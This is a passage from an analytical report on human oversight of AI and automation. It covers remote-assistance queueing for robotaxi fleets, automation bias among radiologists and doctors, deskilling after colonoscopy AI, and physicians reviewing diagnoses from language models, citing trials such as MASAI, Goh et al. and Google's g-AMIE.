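Waymo has 3,000 vehicles and 70 agents. Suppose every vehicle is in service and each needs help once every two hours (*r* = 0.5), for two minutes at a time. This frequency and duration are invented, because Waymo has not disclosed the real figures. The fleet would then generate 1,500 requests an hour and keep 50 agents busy on average. Each agent would be occupied 71% of the time and receive a new request about every three minutes.

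If the requests arrive independently, a car has only about a one in 200 chance of having to wait for a free agent, according to Erlang C, a standard formula from queueing theory. But that chance depends on the size of the team. A small company with one agent for 43 cars would have the same ratio and average workload, yet its cars would find the agent busy about seven times in ten. A legal limit based only on vehicles per person would therefore be too lax for small fleets or too strict for large ones.

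Requests stop being independent when many cars meet the same problem at once. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 600 cars request help at the same time. Handling those requests takes 1,200 minutes of agents' time. If ordinary requests continue at the usual rate, the equivalent of only 20 agents is free for the extra work, so the backlog takes an hour to clear. If agents answer in order of arrival, the last of the 600 cars waits about 17 minutes, and ordinary requests that arrive later wait behind it. Answering urgent requests first would change which cars wait, but the backlog would still take an hour to clear.

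The next table varies the request rate and keeps the other assumptions the same. The request rates, the two minutes per request and the surge of 600 cars are all invented.

| Requests per car per hour | Agents busy on average | Spare agents out of 70 | Time to clear 600 extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 45 | 27 minutes |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 1 hour |
| 0.6 | 60 | 10 | 2 hours |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0 | Never, at this rate |

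An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 requests an hour would look minor on an ordinary day, but it doubles the recovery time. Unfamiliar problems probably also take longer to answer. If each of the 600 requests took four minutes instead of two, recovery would take two hours instead of one, even at the original request rate.

Agents who can see a long queue may also hurry. If they approve plans without checking them properly, the queue shortens but their detection rate falls, just when many cars are in a situation their designers did not expect. An employer that judges agents partly by how fast they resolve requests, as Motional does, needs to make sure it isn't rewarding hasty approvals.

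Doubling the team to 140 agents in the original example would cut the recovery time from an hour to about 13 minutes, but the last of the 600 cars would still wait almost nine minutes, and most of the agents would have little to do on a normal day. A company could instead train other employees to help in a surge, or let one agent's answer apply to every car at the same junction. Sharing answers saves time, but if the agent is wrong, many cars will make the same mistake.

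Whether the wait is dangerous depends mainly on where the cars stop. A car at the kerb can wait nine minutes without much harm, while one in the middle of a junction might block an ambulance. More skilled agents can shorten the queue, but cars can wait safely only if they are designed to stop somewhere safe.

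## Doctors reading medical images with AI

A radiologist who reads scans with AI usually sees its assessment of every patient and has to work out which assessments to reject, whereas a remote agent deals with a driverless car only when the car needs help. A supervisor's mistakes are also easier to count in medicine than in air defence or driverless cars, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether a patient had cancer. Researchers can then compare the AI's assessment and the doctor's decision with the actual outcome.

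### An AI that was wrong on purpose

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it.

The AI was right on all of the first ten mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, says these ten served to establish the system's credibility. The AI was wrong on 12 of the other 40.

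When the AI was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, an error that in practice can send healthy women for further tests.

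The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, but didn't test how the radiologists did with no advice. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have done worse on them even without the wrong suggestions. This difference in difficulty may explain some of the drop from about 80% to 20%, but the drop is probably too large for it to explain all of it.

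These results can go straight into the formula for joint accuracy from the first section. Here *d* is the share of mammograms that a group rated correctly when the AI was wrong, and *f* is the share that it rated incorrectly when the AI was right. The break-even condition then becomes a limit on the AI's accuracy:

a < d/(d + f)

For the inexperienced group, *d* is 19.8% and *f* is 20.3%, so the threshold is about 49%. Dratsch and colleagues report the first two columns below. The last two are this report's calculations from their averages.

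| Radiologists | Correct when AI right | Correct when AI wrong | AI accuracy below which they improve on it | Joint accuracy with an AI that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% | 71% |

The AI in the experiment was right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than the first two groups and about the same as the third.

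These results do not justify removing inexperienced radiologists and keeping the AI. The two rates come from an artificial situation in which the AI made no errors in the first ten cases and then far more than a clinical system makes, and both rates would probably change with a different AI. Each group also had few readers, and their detection rates varied. For a very experienced radiologist, the threshold would be 67% with a detection rate one standard deviation below the group's average, 72% at the average, and 76% one standard deviation above it.

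The BI-RADS scale also complicates the calculation. It has several categories, so a radiologist could reject the AI's wrong rating and still choose another wrong one. The calculation also counts a disagreement between neighbouring categories as heavily as a missed cancer. This may be why every group gave a wrong rating about one time in five even with the right one on the screen. If the very experienced radiologists had overturned only 5% of the AI's right suggestions and kept the same detection rate, they would have improved on any AI less than 90% accurate.

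### Better than the doctor, worse than the machine

A Swedish experiment included the missing comparison with unaided readers, but used a different kind of image. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and decided whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order with made-up AI scores, which pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 of the 21.

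The doctors' average accuracy rose from 64% to 75% when they used the AI, but the AI alone was 86% accurate. A clinic that will have a doctor read the images anyway therefore gains from adding the AI. These figures don't support having a doctor there to correct the AI.

On the three photographs that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 41% unaided to 25% with the AI. Participants switched to a wrong answer in 174 of the 322 cases where their first diagnosis was correct. These three photographs were also harder to begin with, since unaided accuracy on the other 18 was 67%. A similar difference in difficulty could have affected the mammography results.

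The same calculation gives thresholds of about 50% for the medical students and 73% for doctors with at least 11 years' experience, close to those for the least and most experienced radiologists. That is a striking match, but it rests on three photographs. (The paper's tally of individual decisions also implies an accuracy with AI of 70%, where its main results give 75%. The lower figure would reduce the thresholds somewhat.)

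In cancer screening, the AI's most dangerous error is missing a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

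These readers had the domain expertise to find most of those cancers, because they had already found them without help, but their oversight of the tool failed. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the missed cancers less often and more briefly when using the AI, but the differences were tiny, such as 0.54 seconds per glance instead of 0.56. Some readers may therefore have looked at the right spot and decided it was not cancer.

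Readers coped much better with the opposite error, when the AI wrongly marked normal mammograms. They correctly cleared 39% of these with AI, up from 21% without it. This may be because each mark came with a score, and a low score reassured readers about something they had found worrying on their own. In one example from the study, three marks scored between 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six without AI to two with it.

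The test set contained 40 cancers in 60 mammograms, compared with roughly five per 1,000 in ordinary screening, and everyone did the unaided reading first. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in a clinic.

### The Swedish screening trial

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by AI.

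In the study by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the risk score throughout, but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves.

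Sixteen radiologists took part, and 14 had more than five years' experience. Most read about 5,000 or more mammograms a year. Only those with over two years' experience could read alone in the AI group, which excluded one person. Everyone read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for.

The results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

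| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group detected 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into surrounding tissue. Finding more in situ cancers can lead to needless treatment, because some would never have harmed the patient, but the number of in situ cancers with the lowest grade did not rise.

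Finding more cancers at screening is only an intermediate result. The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if it resulted in at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The trial found 12% fewer with AI-supported reading, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported reading therefore passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

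### Giving the AI a different job

The success of MASAI is consistent with the experiments with wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI errs, while the trial measured the combined effect of right and wrong output from a real system that errs much less often. Radiologists in the trial may have followed some of the system's mistakes and still done better overall, as the doctors looking at eardrums did.

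The AI also had a different role, which was mainly to decide where the radiologists' time should go. In the first 80,000 women, the readers detected cancer in about one in 14 mammograms with a score of 10, compared with about one in 5,000 with scores from 1 to 7. A second reader is far more likely to find a missed cancer among the mammograms scored 10, and a radiologist has good reason to be more suspicious of them.

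Lång and colleagues intended the scores to have that effect. They describe their design as trying to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", by making readers more cautious about recalling women at low risk and more willing to recall those at high risk. An AI that proposes a diagnosis sways the reader towards that diagnosis, whether or not it is right for that patient. A risk score also sways the reader, but if the scores are well calibrated, a reader who leans towards them will be right more often than not.

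The radiologists also kept the authority to disagree with the AI, and they used it. They were told to recall women whose mammograms scored in the top 1%, except for obvious false positives. Among the first 80,000 women, 490 scored this high. The radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. It would be useful to know how many of the other 301 were later found to have cancer.

In this part of Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict, so the second reading is less independent than it seems. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and their accuracy fell by about the same amount. In both arms of the trial, second readers may therefore defer to the first radiologist much as doctors defer to AI.

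It is less clear whether hiding the marks until the end helped. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced its rating. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists who saw a shifted rating before making up their minds followed it 36% of the time. Those who had already made their own assessment still changed it to match the AI's error 34% of the time, so reading first gave almost no protection in this study.

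Both figures fell to about 17% with the heatmaps, which could plausibly have helped by letting the radiologists check the AI's reasoning against the image. However, every radiologist used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. The study included only two radiologists at each level of experience, so it provides little evidence about who benefited most. Sánchez also cites research suggesting that explanations of this kind can raise doctors' trust without helping them tell right output from wrong.

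Training might do more if it gave people practice with the tool's errors. In an article by RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, Dratsch recommends teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers worked through 100 cases that displayed the AI's decision beside the true answer, including where any cancer was. Readers can learn what the tool tends to miss from such a set. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was right in all ten opening cases, so readers could only conclude from them that it was always right.

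MASAI tested its arrangement as a whole, so it can't show which part was responsible for the result. The trial did not compare the radiologists with the AI working alone, so it does not show whether they improved on it. The readers worked at a single centre, with one AI system and one make of X-ray machine. Lång and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply where readers are less experienced, and they expect the rule about who may read alone to need revision.

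Reading mammograms with low AI scores remains an unattractive part of the job. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists read 30,464 mammograms with scores from 1 to 7 and found six cancers. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading per cancer. The research on vigilance showed that people are bad at watching for events that rare, and the low score on the screen gives radiologists another reason to relax.

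### Years of experience and the benefit of AI

A hospital might have AI read some images alone. Economists and radiology researchers have made a general case for dividing work in this way. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The predictions did not reliably do so, even though they were accurate enough that radiologists should have benefited from combining them well with their own judgment.

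Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. If a radiologist and the AI both identify a faint shadow as pneumonia, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same feature of the image could have misled both. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

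This finding can be consistent with the mammography experiments, in which radiologists gave the AI too much weight. The same person can ignore good advice on one image and accept bad advice on the next if she has no reliable way to tell them apart. Telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would then fix one error and worsen the other. A general warning that the system is unreliable doesn't show her which advice to reject either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a narrative review, mentions chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after such a warning.

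Letting AI read the low-risk mammograms alone would be consistent with the reasoning of Agarwal and colleagues, but the six women whose cancers the radiologists found among those mammograms would not have been diagnosed until they had symptoms or their next screening. Whether the hours saved could prevent more harm elsewhere depends on how short of radiologists the hospital is.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined which of 140 radiologists gained from AI on 15 diagnostic tasks with chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI affected a radiologist's performance, and weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more than stronger ones. The AI's errors mattered a great deal, since wrong predictions made the radiologists less accurate. Everyone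 who wrote the earlier chest X-ray paper also worked on this one, so neither study independently confirms the other.

Other studies seem to show that experience does matter. It made a large difference in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* reports that misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same.

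The eardrum study helps to reconcile these findings, because it measured the same people with and without AI. Doctors with at least 11 years' experience were the most accurate in both conditions, but the AI helped both groups by similar amounts, raising their accuracy by 11 percentage points and that of doctors with five years or less by 12. When the AI was wrong, the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell by 20 points, from 56% to 36%, while the least experienced doctors' fell by 16. The most experienced doctors still got more of these photographs right, mainly because they were more accurate without AI. Hedman and colleagues use a ratio of errors that shows the less experienced as more easily misled, so which group appears more easily misled depends partly on the measure. Neither measure is precise, because the most experienced group had only 34 doctors.

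Experience is therefore some guide to how well a doctor will perform, but much less of a guide to how well she will use the AI. In the mammography experiment, some of the experienced doctors' apparent resistance to wrong advice may have come from being better at reading mammograms. To find out how well someone performs with a particular tool, an employer would do better to test her with it, including on cases it gets wrong, than to count her years in the job.

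### After the AI is switched off

All these studies examined doctors while they were using AI. Most of the direct evidence on deskilling in medicine comes from one study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes them on the spot. The standard measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

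AI that highlights possible growths on colonoscopy video raises the adenoma detection rate. Sánchez cites one randomised trial with 685 patients in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another with 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the additional adenomas in the first trial were small.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to AI performed without it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

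The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it, although the true effect could be small. Other explanations are harder to rule out, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. If the patients in the second period were healthier, or if the doctors had busier lists that winter, detection could have fallen without any loss of skill. With only 19 doctors, a few might account for much of the change.

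Budzyń and colleagues addressed some of this by adjusting for other factors they had recorded, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI. The centres also used the date of the examination to decide whether a colonoscopy would have AI, which should have stopped doctors from saving AI for the patients they were most worried about. Neither the adjustment nor the assignment by date rules out an unrecorded change that affected everyone at the same time.

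Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time for an experienced endoscopist to forget what an adenoma looks like, and airline pilots kept much of their hand-flying skill after years of automated flight. A doctor who has come to expect a highlighted box might search less carefully when it is missing, and this lapse might disappear after a few weeks without AI. Researchers could check by following the same doctors through such a period, or by testing them on recorded examinations with known adenomas. When Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026, this was still the only study he found that measured the effect directly.

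The difference matters for training because a doctor who has lost a skill needs to learn it again, whereas one who has stopped searching might need only regular sessions without AI and feedback on the results. Until then, patients are at risk in either case, even when the AI is working, because the endoscopist is supposed to notice the growths it misses and will probably notice fewer if she has come to rely on it.

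The MASAI trial offers no reassurance on this point. Lång and colleagues warned that over-reliance could grow once radiologists saw the AI as safe. Because mammograms were randomly assigned to be read with or without AI, the radiologists in the trial spent about half of their sessions reading without it, which is close to the regular manual practice that Bainbridge recommended. Radiologists would lose that practice in a hospital that used AI for every mammogram.

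## Physicians checking the diagnoses of language models

When a mammography tool marks a suspicious area, the radiologist can examine it and decide. A large language model answers a question about a patient with several paragraphs that name a diagnosis, give reasons and propose tests, but don't show the physician where to look for a mistake.

Suppose a man reports a week of lower back pain, and the model concludes that he has strained a muscle and should keep moving. Every sentence of its note may be true, but if its questions did not cover trouble passing urine or numbness between the legs, it could have missed compressed nerves at the base of the spine, which need urgent surgery. The physician can notice that gap only by working through the problem herself. She has to think of the possible causes and the findings that would distinguish them, then check which of those findings the model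 never collected.

Sánchez suggests that AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because inspecting a marked area takes little effort, whereas checking a written conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He offers this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly. If he is right, a physician who has less time to check a diagnosis than to make one will not be able to check it fully.

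### A model that scored higher alone

The best-known early trial took place at the end of 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

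The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Fully qualified physicians did not clearly gain more from the model than those still in training.

The 92% should be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers had refined GPT-4's prompt, while the physicians had no training in writing prompts. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of evidence, which a language model produces more readily than a physician in a hurry. More importantly, clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised the findings, so GPT-4 didn't have to decide what to ask. Goh and colleagues warned against reading the result as support for diagnosis without physicians.

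It is still unclear why the physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them. They may have asked it poor questions, or they may have dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression. Better prompting would fix only the first problem. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a later trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis, so that physicians needed less skill at prompting. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, recent work suggests that physicians benefit more when the model is designed to collaborate in this way or when they have been trained to use AI.

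### Twenty hours of training

A team led by Ihsan Qazi at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran two randomised trials with physicians trained to use language models. In the first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan worked through up to six cases in 75 minutes. LUMS reports that all had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise AI errors. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours. Only one of the two groups could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o.

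Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 27.5 percentage points. The two groups took about the same time per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result measures how much trained physicians gained from the model but not how much the training contributed. Comparing the two countries doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because the trials used different models and the unaided physicians in Pakistan scored far lower than those in the United States, which left more room to improve. In the American trial, untrained physicians gained about 2 of the 16 points by which GPT-4 alone beat unaided physicians, while trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 of about 39. The trained physicians' final score was still slightly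 below that of the untrained Americans.

The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how physicians responded when the model's recommendations were wrong. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians who had also completed a 20-hour course worked through six cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

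| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of each piece of bad advice because they include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three cases was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the loss among those who did may have been larger.

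The training therefore didn't prevent physicians from accepting wrong advice, even though it covered how to evaluate AI output critically. It might still have reduced the harm, but Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

A simple explanation compatible with both trials is that these physicians tended to accept the model's advice, which would raise their scores when it was right and lower them when it was wrong. If the course made them more willing to use the model, it may have kept them from ignoring good advice but done less to help them reject bad advice. The radiologists whom researchers misled with false mammogram ratings had a similar problem, although they could at least look at the image again.

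Physicians might defer less to the AI if they reach their own diagnosis first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds. But the Milan mammography study found that reading the mammograms first gave almost no protection. Diagnosing first also removes much of the time saved by using the AI, because the physician does the whole diagnosis herself.

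There is some evidence that physicians defer less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the notes could also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, in which case the trial would provide little evidence of how they would handle its errors.

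### Signing off after the consultation

In all of these diagnostic trials, the physician handled the case while consulting the model. Google has tested a different division of work, in which the AI talks to the patient and a physician reviews the case afterwards, so she can review several cases in one sitting. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls this asynchronous oversight.

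Their system, g-AMIE, first takes the patient's history by text. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them, but it is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or tell them what to do. A second AI component checks each reply for individual medical advice and rewrites any reply that contains it. When the conversation ends, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician sees both beside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the physician has approved it, so the physician is in the loop.

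The study tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, two groups of clinicians did the AI's part of the job under the same restrictions. One group was 20 physicians with a median of 4.5 years' experience, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who commonly work under a physician's oversight. The 20 reviewing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience and did not know whether a person or the AI had taken the history.

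| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Independent physicians rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

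The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Some of these declines may be less serious than they sound. Reviewers often shortened the AI's wordy notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis, and graders may have marked the shorter notes down. Reviewers also often added instructions to send a patient for more urgent care, which could matter more to the patient than the order of the diagnoses.

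Independent physicians rated the reviewer's final decision favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases. Their most common complaint was poor editing of the notes. In one example, the AI's note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. The system asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, though the two human groups asked about even fewer. A physician who reviews the transcript has to notice that questions about the other 36% are missing.

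Review took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study, though the comparison is approximate because the times come from separate studies. Checking still took more than half as long as doing the whole consultation, which fits Sánchez's view that the two tasks have much in common.

The comparison also favoured the AI. Its developers had designed and tuned it for this way of working, whereas physicians don't normally take a history by text and withhold their opinion. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. They suggest the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians partly because they were more used to working within such limits.

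### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Google's design requires a physician's approval for every patient, while a pilot in Utah requires physicians to review only the initial cases. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic, a health company, announced the pilot in January 2026. It uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes some riskier groups, such as medicines for pain and ADHD. Under the terms announced at launch, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a physician's prior approval, but it refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

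Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than diagnosis, because a clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug. The reviewer mainly has to check for changes, such as a new side effect or another medicine that interacts with the drug, and for overdue blood tests. A general clinician should be able to do this for most common drugs. But if the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, its record might still look complete, and the reviewer would have the same difficulty as with the patient with back pain.

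A review of 250 renewals is too small to show that harmful errors are very rare. If the reviewers find none, and would have noticed every one, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% (the upper 95% confidence limit). If they would notice only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 2%. Over 10,000 later renewals, those rates would mean 120 and 200 harmful errors, though the actual number could be far lower.

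Performance can also change after the count is complete, and clinicians who see one case at a time may not notice. Sánchez describes a commercial model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Spotting such a failure requires oversight across many cases. For prescription renewals, physicians could keep reviewing a random sample for as long as the AI is in use and check it against hospital admissions and pharmacists' reports.

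### Specialists, general clinicians or nobody

Domain expertise matters in checking diagnoses mainly because a reviewer can't notice a missing question unless she knows it should have been asked. Columbia DBMI suggests that physicians use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while less experienced clinicians are more likely to adopt it as their own. Someone with no medical knowledge would have even less to check the explanation against. Researchers have studied this problem with judges who don't know the subject. In the first trial in Pakistan, physicians outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the model seemed to have missed.

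Language models can mislead specialists too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases. After seeing expert reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. The researchers concluded that the surgeons had been too ready to accept plausible but incorrect reasoning. This suggests that a good reference answer may help even a specialist, although there is rarely one for a new patient.

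General clinicians have an advantage over specialists when nobody yet knows what is wrong. A cardiologist reviewing advice about chest pain may be quick to notice a missed heart attack but slower to think of gallstones. Half of the scenarios in Google's study involved conditions that British guidance does not expect physician associates to handle alone. The reviewers were all primary care physicians, so the study can't show what specialists would have added. It seems reasonable to have a generalist review the first assessment and a specialist review treatment advice within a narrow field, such as chemotherapy doses.

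The case for having no reviewer is that, in several studies, physicians did not improve on the model's results. In both the American trial and the first Pakistani one, the model alone did better than physicians who used it, and Google's reviewers worsened more diagnoses than they improved. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. Newer models may strengthen this case. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, an April 2026 paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues tested a language model on 76 emergency department cases. At initial triage, the model identified the correct diagnosis or something close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the attending physicians.

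There is also a precedent for AI that works without specialist review. Sánchez cites a trial in which a system checked retinal photographs from 900 people with diabetes for damage. It detected 87.2% of those with damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. That system answers one question about one kind of image, and the researchers could compare every answer with a reference standard. A chatbot that advises any patient about any symptom has no comparable limit, so good average performance could hide poor results for some group of patients.

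The results for language models also come mostly from written cases, in which someone else had gathered the facts or an actor supplied them. Brodeur and colleagues caution that their results apply only to reasoning about text, and they call for trials with patients. A real patient may leave out a symptom, misunderstand a question or need an examination. Someone must also be accountable for the result. Sánchez reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. But a physician who approves advice without examining it is recorded as responsible for it but adds very little safety.

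Given this evidence, asking a reviewer to reassess the whole diagnosis may be a poor use of her time. She could instead begin with the transcript and a list of warning signs for the patient's symptoms, check which questions the AI left out, and contact the patient for the answers. For the man with back pain, that would mean asking about his bladder and any numbness before reading the AI's conclusion. She would also need the authority to send him to hospital whatever the AI advised. None of the trials tested this narrower role, so it isn't clear how many errors it would catch or how much time it would save.

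## Engineers supervising AI software agents

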